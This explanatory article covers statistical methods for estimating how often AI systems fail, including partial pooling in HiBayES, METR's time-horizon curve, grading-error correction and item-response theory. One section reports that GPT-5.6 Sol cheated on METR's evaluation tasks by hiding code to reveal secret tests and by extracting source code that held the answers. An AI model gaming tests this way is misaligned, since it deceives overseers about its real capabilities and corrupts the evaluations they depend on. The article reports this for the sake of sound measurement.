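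Models may have more privileged knowledge of things other than their own success, but the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. In one experiment it describes, a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. In another, models' judgments about grammar matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched other models' word probabilities. Success is probably harder to predict than behaviour using only information inside the model, because it also depends on facts outside the model. *Masked by Consensus* cites evidence that a model's internal state looks the same when it recalls a wrong fact as when it recalls a right one.

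Private signals may matter more for a system that rarely fails, but this is still an open question. Models often get the same questions wrong, which is why one model's record helps to predict another's failures. A very capable system solves most of the tasks that weaker models fail, so its few remaining failures may be unique to it. Other models' records would then help least, and any private signal would be most valuable. The models in these comparisons failed often, so the results mostly reflect difficulties that many models share. A better test would use tasks that the system fails but other models complete.

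## Pooling failures across groups of tasks at the UK AI Security Institute

A developer can also use the system's results on other kinds of task as evidence about how often it fails. Suppose a coding agent has made 20 changes to payroll software without a failure. That record alone is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, but a rate that high is unlikely if the agent seldom fails at other programming work. Partial pooling combines both kinds of evidence by estimating the failure rate for each group of tasks partly from its own data and partly from the other groups' data.

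The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, built this method into HiBayES, its statistical software for evaluations. The paper *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) explains the underlying model and demonstrates it in three analyses using two sets of test results.

### Three groups of 20 attempts

Suppose the other groups supply a prior worth 50 attempts at a 2% failure rate, or 1 failure and 49 successes. This is the distribution Beta(1, 49), and it updates in the same way as the flat prior for a single group. After f failures in n attempts, the estimated failure rate is

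(1 + f)/(50 + n)

Three groups with 0, 1 and 4 failures in 20 attempts each therefore get estimates of 1.4%, 2.9% and 7.1%, instead of 0%, 5% and 20%. Each estimate is a weighted average, with 2/7 of the weight on the group's own rate and 5/7 on the 2% from the other groups. Statisticians call this pull towards the common average "shrinkage".

Shrinkage reduces total error because most of the variation in such small samples is luck. If the true failure rates follow the prior, they vary between groups with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points, a variance of 3.8. The luck of 20 attempts adds a variance of 9.6. Only 3.8/(3.8 + 9.6), or 2/7, of the variation in the observed rates is therefore real, which is exactly the weight that each group's own rate receives. The mean squared error of the observed rates is 9.6. For the pooled estimates it is

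(2/7)² × 9.6 + (5/7)² × 3.8 ≈ 2.7

The first term is the remaining error from chance, and the second is the error from pulling every group's estimate towards 2%. Pooling lowers the total by 71% and the typical error from 3.1 percentage points to 1.7. It would still reduce total error if the true rates varied twice as much as the prior assumes.

That improvement is an average over groups, and pooling makes the estimates for some groups worse. It improves estimates for groups with true failure rates between about 0.3% and 12%. For a group with a true failure rate of 20%, the pooled estimate averages 7.1%, and the typical error rises from 9 to 13 percentage points.

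The uncertainty around the pooled estimate barely reflects this. After 4 failures in 20 attempts, the pooled 95% interval runs from 2.4% to 14%, and the model gives a less than 1 in 1,000 chance that the failure rate is 20% or more. The exact interval from the group's own data is 6% to 44%. An overseer who saw only the pooled figures would conclude that this group needed somewhat more checking than most, even though one in five of its attempts was going to fail.

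### The levels of HiBayES

This example assumed a strength for the prior. HiBayES estimates it from the results, using a statistical model with several levels. Repeated attempts at a task form the lowest level. Tasks are grouped into benchmarks, and benchmarks into domains such as coding. Each AI model has results in several domains.

The calculation uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success probability. Log-odds can take any value, so the model can add effects together without producing a probability below 0% or above 100%. For a comparison of two AI models, the structure is

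log-odds of success = overall average + effect of the AI model + effect of the domain + effect of the benchmark

Each effect comes from a normal distribution centred on zero, and the software estimates its standard deviation, or spread. If an AI model's results on different coding benchmarks are similar, the estimated spread is small and the benchmarks' estimates move close together. If the results differ widely, the spread is large and each benchmark's estimate stays close to its own success rate. The binomial formula then gives the expected number of correct answers from the success probability.

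For agents, Luettgau and colleagues add a success probability for each task, drawn from a Beta distribution whose mean depends on the AI model, the task's difficulty and the amount of reasoning the model does. This allows for a model that reliably succeeds at one task and reliably fails at another of similar difficulty.

### Three analyses

The first analysis covers Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The average over all the questions is 78%, because most of them were reasoning questions. HiBayES puts overall performance midway between the two domains, with a wide interval, and Luettgau and colleagues regard the plain average as an overestimate. But a user who asked for coding and reasoning in the same proportions as the test would see about 78% success. For a self-model, the separate estimates for coding and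 reasoning are more useful than either average.

A comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o used two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. GPT-4o did better on DS-1000, a set of data science problems, and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Ordinary significance tests found the same two differences. Each benchmark had between 257 and 3,498 questions, so pooling had little to correct. Failure was also common. For example, the pooled success rate on DS-1000 was about 50% for GPT-4o and 37% for Claude.

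The agent data came from GAIA, the same set of 165 assistant tasks that Zhang and colleagues used. Four AI models made 11,650 attempts in total, usually ten per task at each level of reasoning effort. On most tasks, a model succeeded every time or failed every time. HiBayES fitted these results better when it gave each task a separate probability. More reasoning helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but it helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks.

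Because of the all-or-nothing pattern, an evaluator learns more from new tasks than from repeated runs of the same ones. If the outcomes of two attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.8, running every task ten times instead of once reduces the variance of the estimated success rate by only 18%, since 0.8 + 0.2/10 = 0.82. Using ten times as many different tasks would reduce it by 90%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) likewise separates the randomness of repeated runs from differences between tasks, because repeating the same tasks reduces only the error from the first.

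#### Performance with few data points

Luettgau and colleagues recommend HiBayES for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, but their paper doesn't test it by cutting a large dataset down to that size. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a later comparison that uses the same software, examines small datasets and finds that HiBayES's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results at random. This stability doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because an estimate that hardly moved from its prior would also be very stable and could still be wrong.

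A simulation in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), also from the institute, was less encouraging. Pilditch used a similar model to pool results across tasks, and its 94% intervals contained the true success rate only about 80% of the time. Pilditch warns that intervals can also be too narrow when the true success rate is close to 0% or, as with a system that rarely fails, close to 100%, because shrinkage moves them away from the true value.

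### How strongly to pool

The strength of the prior most affects the estimates for the groups with the highest observed failure rates. The table below shows the estimated failure rates for the same three groups under different priors, centred on 2% unless stated otherwise.

| Prior | 0 failures in 20 | 1 failure in 20 | 4 failures in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| Worth 10 attempts | 0.7% | 4.0% | 14.0% |
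| Worth 50 attempts | 1.4% | 2.9% | 7.1% |
| Worth 250 attempts | 1.9% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Worth 50 attempts, with a 5% chance that the group is unusual | 1.4% | 2.9% | 12.9% |

HiBayES learns how strongly to pool, but it starts from a prior on the spread between groups, and a dataset with few failures does little to correct that prior. In the comparison of Claude with GPT-4o, the prior strongly favours spreads below about 0.2 in log-odds. To convert a spread σ into a number of attempts, note that n attempts at failure rate p determine the log-odds with a variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)). Setting this equal to σ² gives

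n ≈ 1/(σ²p(1 − p))

A prior with a spread of 0.1 therefore carries as much weight as about 400 attempts when half of all attempts fail, but about 5,100 when 2% do. The stronger prior would pull the estimate for the group with 4 failures in 20 attempts down to 2.1%. On the benchmarks in the paper, hundreds or thousands of answers per group outweighed the prior. An evaluator studying rare failures would have far less data and should allow a larger spread from the start. At a 2% failure rate, a spread of 1 carries as much weight as about 50 attempts.

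#### A prior with heavier tails

The last row of the table uses a prior that allows for exceptions. It assumes that 95% of groups follow Beta(1, 49) and that the other 5% could have any failure rate from 0% to 100% with equal probability. An ordinary group produces exactly 4 failures in 20 attempts 0.42% of the time, and an unusual group does so 4.76% of the time. After 4 failures, the chance that the group is unusual is therefore

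(0.05 × 4.76)/(0.05 × 4.76 + 0.95 × 0.42) ≈ 0.37

The group's estimated failure rate is 7.1% if the group is ordinary and 22.7% if it is unusual. Weighting these estimates by the probability of each case gives 12.9%. The estimated chance that the group's failure rate is at least 20% rises from less than 0.1% to 22%, while the estimates for the groups with 0 and 1 failures hardly change.

The difference is larger with more data. In the running example, where 8 of 40 schema changes failed, the original prior gives an estimate of 10% and the heavier-tailed one gives 17.6%. The published HiBayES models use normal distributions, which have thin tails. An analyst who expected a few very weak areas could instead use Student's t distributions, which allow more extreme values.

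The heavier-tailed prior also causes more false alarms. About one ordinary group in 180 will have 4 or more failures in 20 attempts by chance, and this prior will make such groups look worse than they are. The trade-off is usually worthwhile for an overseer, because a false alarm leads to some extra testing, while an undetected weak area can keep causing failures.

### Testing where the uncertainty is greatest

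More attempts will correct the estimate whatever the prior. If the group with 4 failures continues to fail 20% of the time, its estimate under the original prior will reach 10% after 40 attempts in total and 15% after 130. An evaluator can correct the estimate sooner by giving that group a larger share of the attempts. Its posterior variance is nearly five times that of the group with no failures, so 20 more attempts on it are expected to remove nearly five times as much squared error as 20 more on the other group.

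Pilditch's software, optstop, automates this kind of decision. It keeps testing a group of tasks until the 97% interval for its success rate is narrower than a chosen width, 5 points by default, or until further attempts barely narrow it. It also stops repeating individual tasks whose results are already clear. In nine trials with about 200 tasks and ten planned attempts at each, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts. The average scores with and without early stopping differed by 0.6 points out of 100. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a similar procedure, in which the evaluator adds samples until the intervals reach a set width and may reuse evidence from earlier tests where that is justified.

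These savings do not show that early stopping is safe for a system that rarely fails, because the AI models in optstop's three pass-or-fail trials succeeded about 5%, 50% and 83% of the time. A 5-point interval is also far too wide to be useful when the success rate is near 100%. With a flat prior, a single group would reach that width after about 70 attempts without a failure, when its failure rate could still be almost 5%.

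The software, optstop, has a safeguard against missing rare successes, but not rare failures. When estimated performance is below 1%, it multiplies the width of the interval by five before deciding whether to stop. This suits a test for dangerous capabilities, where a single success may be important. Pilditch argues that rare failures matter less when the aim is to measure how well a model does something it clearly can do. For a self-model, however, rare failures matter more than rare successes. An evaluator could apply the safeguard to rare failures by recording failures as 1 and successes as 0. In the flat-prior calculation, this would raise the required number of attempts without a failure from about 70 to about 350.

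Even then, optstop would need another change for the running example. It limits each task's success probability to between 0.25% and 99.75% to keep its calculations stable, but the 960 ordinary tasks succeed 99.8% of the time.

Testing where the posterior is widest can also miss a weak group that has been lucky. A group with a true failure rate of 20% has a 1.2% chance of completing 20 attempts without a failure. Its posterior would then be one of the narrowest, so it would be among the last to be tested further. Setting a minimum number of attempts for every group reduces this risk, since the chance that such a group shows no failures falls to about 1 in 7,500 after 40 attempts.

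### Checks on held-out groups

An evaluator can check whether pooling is appropriate by leaving out one group of tasks, estimating the prior from the others and comparing the prediction with that group's results. If the group were included, its own failures would widen the prior and make it look less unusual.

For the group with 4 failures in 20, the prior from the other groups gives a 0.6% chance of a result at least that bad. This would be strong evidence that the group doesn't belong with the rest if it were the only one checked, but across 25 groups there is a 13% chance that at least one will look this bad even when the prior is right. Eight failures in 40 attempts would be better evidence, because the chance of a result at least that bad is about 0.1% for one group and 3% for at least one of 25. The evaluator should run more tests on any group that fails the check and report that group's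 own failure rate next to the pooled estimate.

The check can also show that the groups are too broad. Pilditch notes that broad groups need fewer attempts to reach a given precision but can hide differences between tasks. Optstop analyses each group separately, so splitting a group in two leaves each half with only its own data. HiBayES can share data between the halves, but the analyst has to specify which other groups they resemble.

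### Describing tasks by their demands

Ordinary partial pooling pulls a group's estimated failure rate towards the average of all the groups. Pulling it towards the rates of groups that are difficult for the same reasons would be better. An evaluator can do this by rating each task on what it requires and letting the expected failure rate depend on the ratings.

In the running example, suppose the 40 schema changes, which fail 20% of the time, have a rating of 4 for logical reasoning, and the other 960 tasks, which fail 0.2% of the time, have a rating of 2. A straight line through these two points in log-odds gives a failure rate of 2.2% at a rating of 3. The system can therefore estimate its chance of success on a new kind of task with that rating before trying it. For a new group with a rating of 4, the estimated failure rate would start at 20%, whereas ordinary pooling would start it near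 the overall average of 1%.

However, comparing two groups of tasks cannot show that logical reasoning is the cause. Schema changes differ from the other tasks in many ways, and ten failures are too few to separate the effects of those differences. A developer needs a large and varied set of results to find out which demands matter.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues assembled such a set in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the question is, each on a scale from 0 to 5 and above. Another score measures how hard the answer is to guess. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings that five people had agreed on.

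The researchers then tested 15 language models on the questions and drew up a capability profile for each. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, measured on questions where no other demand is higher. Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for natural science knowledge. In a simplified example from Zhou and colleagues, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand is 4 and the model's ability on that scale is only 2.

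For their forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each language model. Each predictor was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and estimated the chance of a correct answer from only the question's 19 ratings. They tested the predictors on new questions from familiar tasks, and on tasks and whole benchmarks left out of training. Their averages across language models give more weight to the more accurate ones.

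| Questions | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| From unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| From unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question, did equally well on familiar tasks, with an AUROC of 0.84. Its AUROC fell to 0.79 on unfamiliar tasks, with an ECE of 0.075, and dropped much further on unfamiliar benchmarks. The ratings appear to carry over better because they describe difficulty in terms that apply to every benchmark, while a predictor trained on question text can learn features of particular question sets. Once the ratings existed, training a predictor on them took 4 seconds on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning the Llama model took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

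The models failed often in these tests. The most accurate language model, OpenAI's o1, got 16% of the questions wrong, or about 2,500, and the least accurate got 90% wrong. An average calibration error of 4 percentage points is tolerable at those rates, but it is four times the failure rate of a system that fails 1% of the time. Ten failures would also be too few to fit a random forest to ratings on 19 scales, though Zhou and colleagues report that six of the scales predict nearly as well as all 19.

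A developer could instead learn the effects of the demands from other models' results and use the system's own failures only to adjust them. The demand ratings would set the centre of each group's prior, and partial pooling would combine that prior with the group's own results. If the ratings of the group with 4 failures in 20 implied a failure rate of 10%, a prior worth 50 attempts would contain 5 failures, and the estimate would be 9/70, or 12.9%. The heavier-tailed prior gives the same estimate, but this method also applies to similar groups that have had no failures yet.

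Accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks fell most for the reasoning models, whose AUROCs dropped by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues say this is probably because the 20 benchmarks leave many combinations of demands untested and contain too few questions that are hard enough for the strongest models. Evaluators can use the ratings to choose questions that fill the gaps and to add harder ones. *Scales++* (2025) already uses 16 of the scales to select small sets of questions that represent whole benchmarks. For a system that rarely fails, adding harder questions would be more valuable than filling the gaps, because a few hundred of them could produce more failures than thousands of its usual tasks. METR's time horizon applies the same principle to a single demand, task length.

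## METR's time horizon, a capability curve fitted to few failures

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, uses software tasks of widely varying difficulty, which it rates by how long each takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, a measure based on these ratings. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds on half its attempts, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of them.

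The curve behind METR's time horizon gives an AI system's probability of success on a task of any length. The system could use its curve as a simple self-model if it could judge how long a task would take a person. But most of the failures used to fit the curve come from long tasks, so its estimates for short, routine tasks depend heavily on the shape that METR assumes.

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 set, from January 2026, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest takes a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each AI model usually makes eight attempts at each task, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, or an expert's estimate where METR has no usable times. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with this set, and the new figures were generally within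 the old margins of error.

### The fitted curve

METR's note of March 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, gives the formula. The chance p that a model completes a task of length t is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

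p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

With a slope of 1, a task half as long has twice the odds of success. METR fits h and β separately for each AI model, choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. It weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore has as much influence as four unrelated tasks.

Solving the second formula for t gives the horizon for any success rate p:

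horizon at p = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

At 50% the bracket equals 1 and the horizon is h. At 80% it equals 1/4. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and METR's figures imply a slope of about 0.595. Its 80% horizon is therefore

12 hours × (1/4)^(1/0.595) ≈ 12 hours × 0.097 ≈ 1 hour 10 minutes

The 80% horizon is read off the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so it is not a separate measurement. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, METR (2026) explains that better performance on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve. METR had added the 80% figure mainly as a check on the 50% one.

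METR estimates the margin of error with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws a random sample of task families with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. It then recalculates the weights and refits the curve, and repeats this many times. The spread of the resulting horizons gives the interval, which for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the interval's width to the small number of very long tasks and to how close the model is to solving the whole set. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

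The upper end of that interval is high because failures are scarce there too. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs tasks a model can't do to put an upper bound on its ability, and that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. If a model passed every task, the fit would keep improving as h increased, and the method would give no finite horizon.

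### A few failures on short tasks

AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them. To see how much this matters, METR changed Opus 4.6's record to show a pass on every task under 15 minutes, then refitted the curve. Although the change only improved the record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours.

METR's method chooses the curve with the lowest log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose a model makes 50 attempts at one-minute tasks and fails once. A steep curve that predicts 99.8% success has a total penalty of 6.3, nearly all of it from the failure. A shallower curve that predicts 98% has a total penalty of 4.9. A few such failures therefore pull the fit towards the shallower curve.

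A logistic curve has a single slope parameter, so flattening it for short tasks also flattens it for long ones. The results on tasks of several hours keep the middle of the curve roughly in place. The flatter curve is lower for shorter tasks and higher for longer ones, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Because there are no tasks over 30 hours, there is little evidence at the far end to lower it.

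The following success probabilities come from METR's published horizons, taking the altered 80% horizon to be 2 hours 10 minutes.

| Task length | Opus 4.6's actual record | With no failures under 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.8% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 69% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

The two curves' 50% horizons differ by a factor of only 1.3, but their failure rates for one-minute tasks differ by a factor of ten. The horizon for 99% success is about 20 seconds on the shallower curve and 5 minutes on the steeper one. A system that rarely fails needs this high-success end of the curve for its self-model. Neither estimate is trustworthy, because the steeper curve doesn't account for failures that happened, and the shallower curve's failure rate for short tasks is based partly on results from long ones.

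Until 3 March 2026, METR's software included a penalty on large values of β, which unintentionally made every curve's slope slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons.

### Other curves and their held-out error

METR tried several ways to make the fit less sensitive to odd failures. One is a reliability ceiling, which multiplies the logistic curve's success probability by 0.995, so that even the shortest task has at least a 1 in 200 chance of failure. METR based the number on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 times, and says it didn't consider the choice carefully. For Opus 4.6, the ceiling lowers the 50% horizon only to about 11 hours, a much smaller change than removing the short failures. This suggests that short failures are more common than 1 in 200.

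An evaluator would need a lot of data to estimate the ceiling instead of assuming it. METR's set includes 66 very short tasks. If a model either always or never succeeds at a given task, then even after it passes all 66, the 95% upper bound on the share of such tasks it fails is 4.4%. The assumed ceiling also determines the result for any overseer interested in very high reliability, because under a ceiling of 99.5%, no task is short enough to have a 99.9% chance of success.

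Another option is to replace the logistic curve with one that approaches 100% more slowly. Where the logistic curve reaches 98%, the Cauchy curve, an extreme case, can still be at 92%, so a failure there is less surprising and affects the fit less. METR also tried a Weibull curve, borrowed from the study of survival times, and several methods that follow the observed success rates without assuming a particular formula. Another version lets the attempts at one task share a success probability that differs from the curve's prediction, as HiBayES does for agents.

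The last main alternative gives every AI model the same slope and lets only the horizon vary. Other models' failures then help determine how quickly Opus 4.6's success rate falls with task length. This is the limit of partial pooling, because Opus 4.6's own results have no special influence on its slope.

To compare the curves, METR left out one family of tasks at a time for each AI model, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the results on the missing family. The common slope gave the best predictions by both squared error and log loss. METR had first tried moving each model's slope part of the way towards the average, and the predictions kept improving the further it moved them. Estimating a separate slope for each model evidently added more noise than information. Most of the other logistic versions, the Weibull curve and one of the formula-free methods had similar errors to each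 other.

For Opus 4.6, the common slope implies a 50% horizon of about 8.4 hours, an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours and a 99% horizon of about 2 minutes. The separate fits put the 99% horizon at 20 seconds and 5 minutes. The common slope has the best held-out score, which is a good reason to prefer it overall but weak evidence of its accuracy at 99%. The score is averaged over the whole set, so it depends mostly on tasks where success is uncertain, and a small error near 100% barely changes it.

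### Public tasks and uncertain task lengths

The choice of tasks affects the result at least as much as the choice of curve. METR has published 34 of its 228 tasks, so a model could have seen them in training. Leaving them out moves most models' 50% horizons up or down by 5–10%, but it reduces Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of this fall comes from RE-Bench, a group of five machine learning research tasks in which the model has to optimise something. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one task that Opus 4.5 had failed every time. On three others, the success rate rose from 25% or 50% to between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in some simple checks. METR concludes that Opus 4.6 is probably just good at optimisation and that a handful of long tasks can move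 a horizon by several hours.

The lengths of the tasks are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than recorded, because some are in that group only because their lengths were overestimated. This raises the strongest models' 50% horizons. Capping task lengths at 8 hours lowers recent models' horizons by 10–15%.

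METR also tried to remove the effect of noise in the task lengths. It added progressively more noise to them, recorded how the horizon changed, and extrapolated the trend back to zero noise. This table shows the results for Opus 4.6. The unadjusted figures are calculated from the percentage changes METR reports.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon, private tasks only | 50% horizon, adjusted for noise |
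|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slope (standard) | 12.0 h | 1.2 h | 7.2 h | 7.6 h |
| Reliability ceiling | 11.2 h | 1.3 h | 7.0 h | 7.1 h |
| Common slope | 8.4 h | 1.6 h | 5.8 h | 7.9 h |
| Weibull | 11.2 h | 1.1 h | 7.5 h | 6.8 h |

After the adjustment, the four curves nearly agree, but the adjustment is very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, the effect on the horizon ranged from no change to a 150% increase.

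METR calculates task lengths only from the people who succeeded, who were probably faster on average than those who failed or gave up. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widens the intervals by 14%. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more secure than any single model's curve.

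### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

A horizon also depends on what counts as a failure. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

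METR normally counts these attempts as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no results left. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

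The right label for a cheating attempt depends on what the overseer wants the self-model to predict. If the overseer wants to predict whether the system will complete the work as instructed, the attempt is a failure. If the overseer wants to predict what the system could do when cheating is impossible, the right label is unknown, since the system might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts doesn't avoid the problem, because it assumes that the system would have done as well on them without cheating as it did on the other attempts. METR also believes that the prompt and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats, so a success probability measured under one set of instructions may be wrong under another.

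### Correcting for grading errors

Undetected cheating is one example of label error, in which the recorded result differs from the true one. For a system that rarely fails, good work wrongly marked as a failure is the more damaging kind.

Suppose a system fails 1% of its tasks. The grader catches 90% of the failures and wrongly fails 2% of the successes. The reported failure rate is

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0288

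or 2.9%, almost three times the true rate. Of every 29 reported failures, only 9 are real. If the grader's error rates are known, rearranging the equation recovers the true rate:

true failure rate = (reported rate − b)/(a − b)

Here a is the share of failures that the grader catches and b is the share of successes that it wrongly marks as failures. In the example, (0.0288 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

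The correction is fragile because it subtracts two numbers of similar size. If the grader fails 1% of good work instead of 2%, the corrected failure rate should be 2.1%, not 1.0%. If it fails 3%, the formula gives a negative rate. An error in a matters much less, since changing it from 90% to 80% raises the corrected rate only from 1.0% to 1.1%.

The developer has to check a lot of work to measure b precisely enough. Suppose they run the grader on 500 pieces of work known to be good and it wrongly fails 10. The exact 95% interval for b is about 1% to 3.6%, so the system's failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 2.2%. Reducing the uncertainty that b adds to this rate to half a percentage point either way would take about 4,000 pieces of good work.

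Rechecking every reported failure takes less work. In 1,000 tasks there would be about 29, and an accurate human reviewer would confirm 9. Dividing 9 by the grader's 90% catch rate gives an estimate of 10 real failures. Rechecking also shows the developer which tasks failed, whereas the formula corrects only the total. Its weakness is that the catch rate is hard to measure. Only about one of the 971 passed tasks is a real failure, so a review of a few hundred would probably find none, and the developer would learn little about how many failures the grader misses.

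Uncorrected grading errors also make differences between kinds of task look smaller. In the running example, the system fails 20% of schema changes and 0.2% of other tasks, but the grader described above would report 19.6% and 2.2%. Schema changes would seem 9 times as risky as other tasks instead of nearly 100 times. A self-model trained on these labels would greatly overestimate how often the system fails at the other tasks.

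The same scoring errors would flatten METR's curve. If a scorer wrongly failed 2% of good answers, a model that never failed a one-minute task would appear to succeed on 98% of them. Counting these errors as real failures on easy tasks would lower the 80% horizon and could raise the 50% one. An evaluator should inspect failures on short tasks by hand before choosing a curve to fit them.

### Estimating difficulty with item-response theory

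METR's curve gives the same success probability to every task of the same length. Item-response theory, which comes from educational testing, can distinguish between tasks of the same length by difficulty. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the record of who answered what correctly. A question that most strong students get wrong gets a high difficulty estimate, however long it takes to answer.

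Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, applied this method to METR's results for 26 AI models. Their main model is

log-odds of success = α − βθ

where α is the AI model's ability and θ is the task's difficulty. The slope β is the same for all the AI models. The expected difficulty depends on human time through a spline, a smooth curve that can bend but in this case never falls. Each task family can be harder or easier than its length suggests, and so can each task.

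The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI models. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of time, as METR assumes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their method against METR's common-slope curve on task families left out of the fit. Their method had the better average on all 12 measures they used, which were based on proper scoring rules. Most of the improvement was for older AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same curves, so the new one does little to settle how long a task Opus 4.6 can do.

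As on GAIA, an AI model usually either passed every attempt at a task or failed every attempt. This happened for 83% of the pairings of a model with a task, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent given the task's length. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model therefore gives less weight to extra attempts at the same task.

The main attraction for a system that rarely fails is that it can learn which tasks are hard from other models' failures. Suppose two tasks each take a person 30 minutes, but other AI models fail the second much more often. The fit might give the tasks βθ values of 1 and 4. A new system with an ability of 6 would have a 99.3% chance of completing the first and an 88% chance of completing the second. A curve based only on task length would give about 94% for both. The new system needs its own results only to estimate its ability, which is a single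 number.

However, a single number can't represent a weakness peculiar to one system. If a new system is much worse than other models at schema changes, the method will rate those tasks as easy and overestimate the system's chances. Nguyen and Fithian assume in their analysis that one ability for each model and one difficulty for each task describe the results well enough, but they list this as a question to check.

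Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used a Bayesian version of item-response theory. Four models of how AI ability grows over time fitted METR's data equally well but gave very different forecasts. Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. The alternatives METR tried in March changed Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by only a factor of two, but METR had not yet explored Bayesian models or models in which a task's difficulty differs from its length.

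### Criticisms and the update of November 2026

Some critics object to the 50% threshold. In May 2026, when the best models had reached horizons of about 16 hours, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that such a low bar gives no information about reliability and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. METR's formula can produce a 99% horizon, but the estimates for Opus 4.6 above range from 20 seconds to 5 minutes. METR also has too few tasks to measure a 99% horizon directly. Even if a model passed all 228, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be 1.3%, and that bound applies to the whole set, not to tasks of any one length.

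Witkin's *Against the METR graph* calls METR's tasks contrived and the sample of people it timed small and biased. METR's original paper had already acknowledged much of the first criticism. It says that, unlike much real work, the tasks are all scored by a program, none involves other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. METR's analysis of noise only partly addresses the second criticism, because random variation between people can't reveal a bias they all share. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

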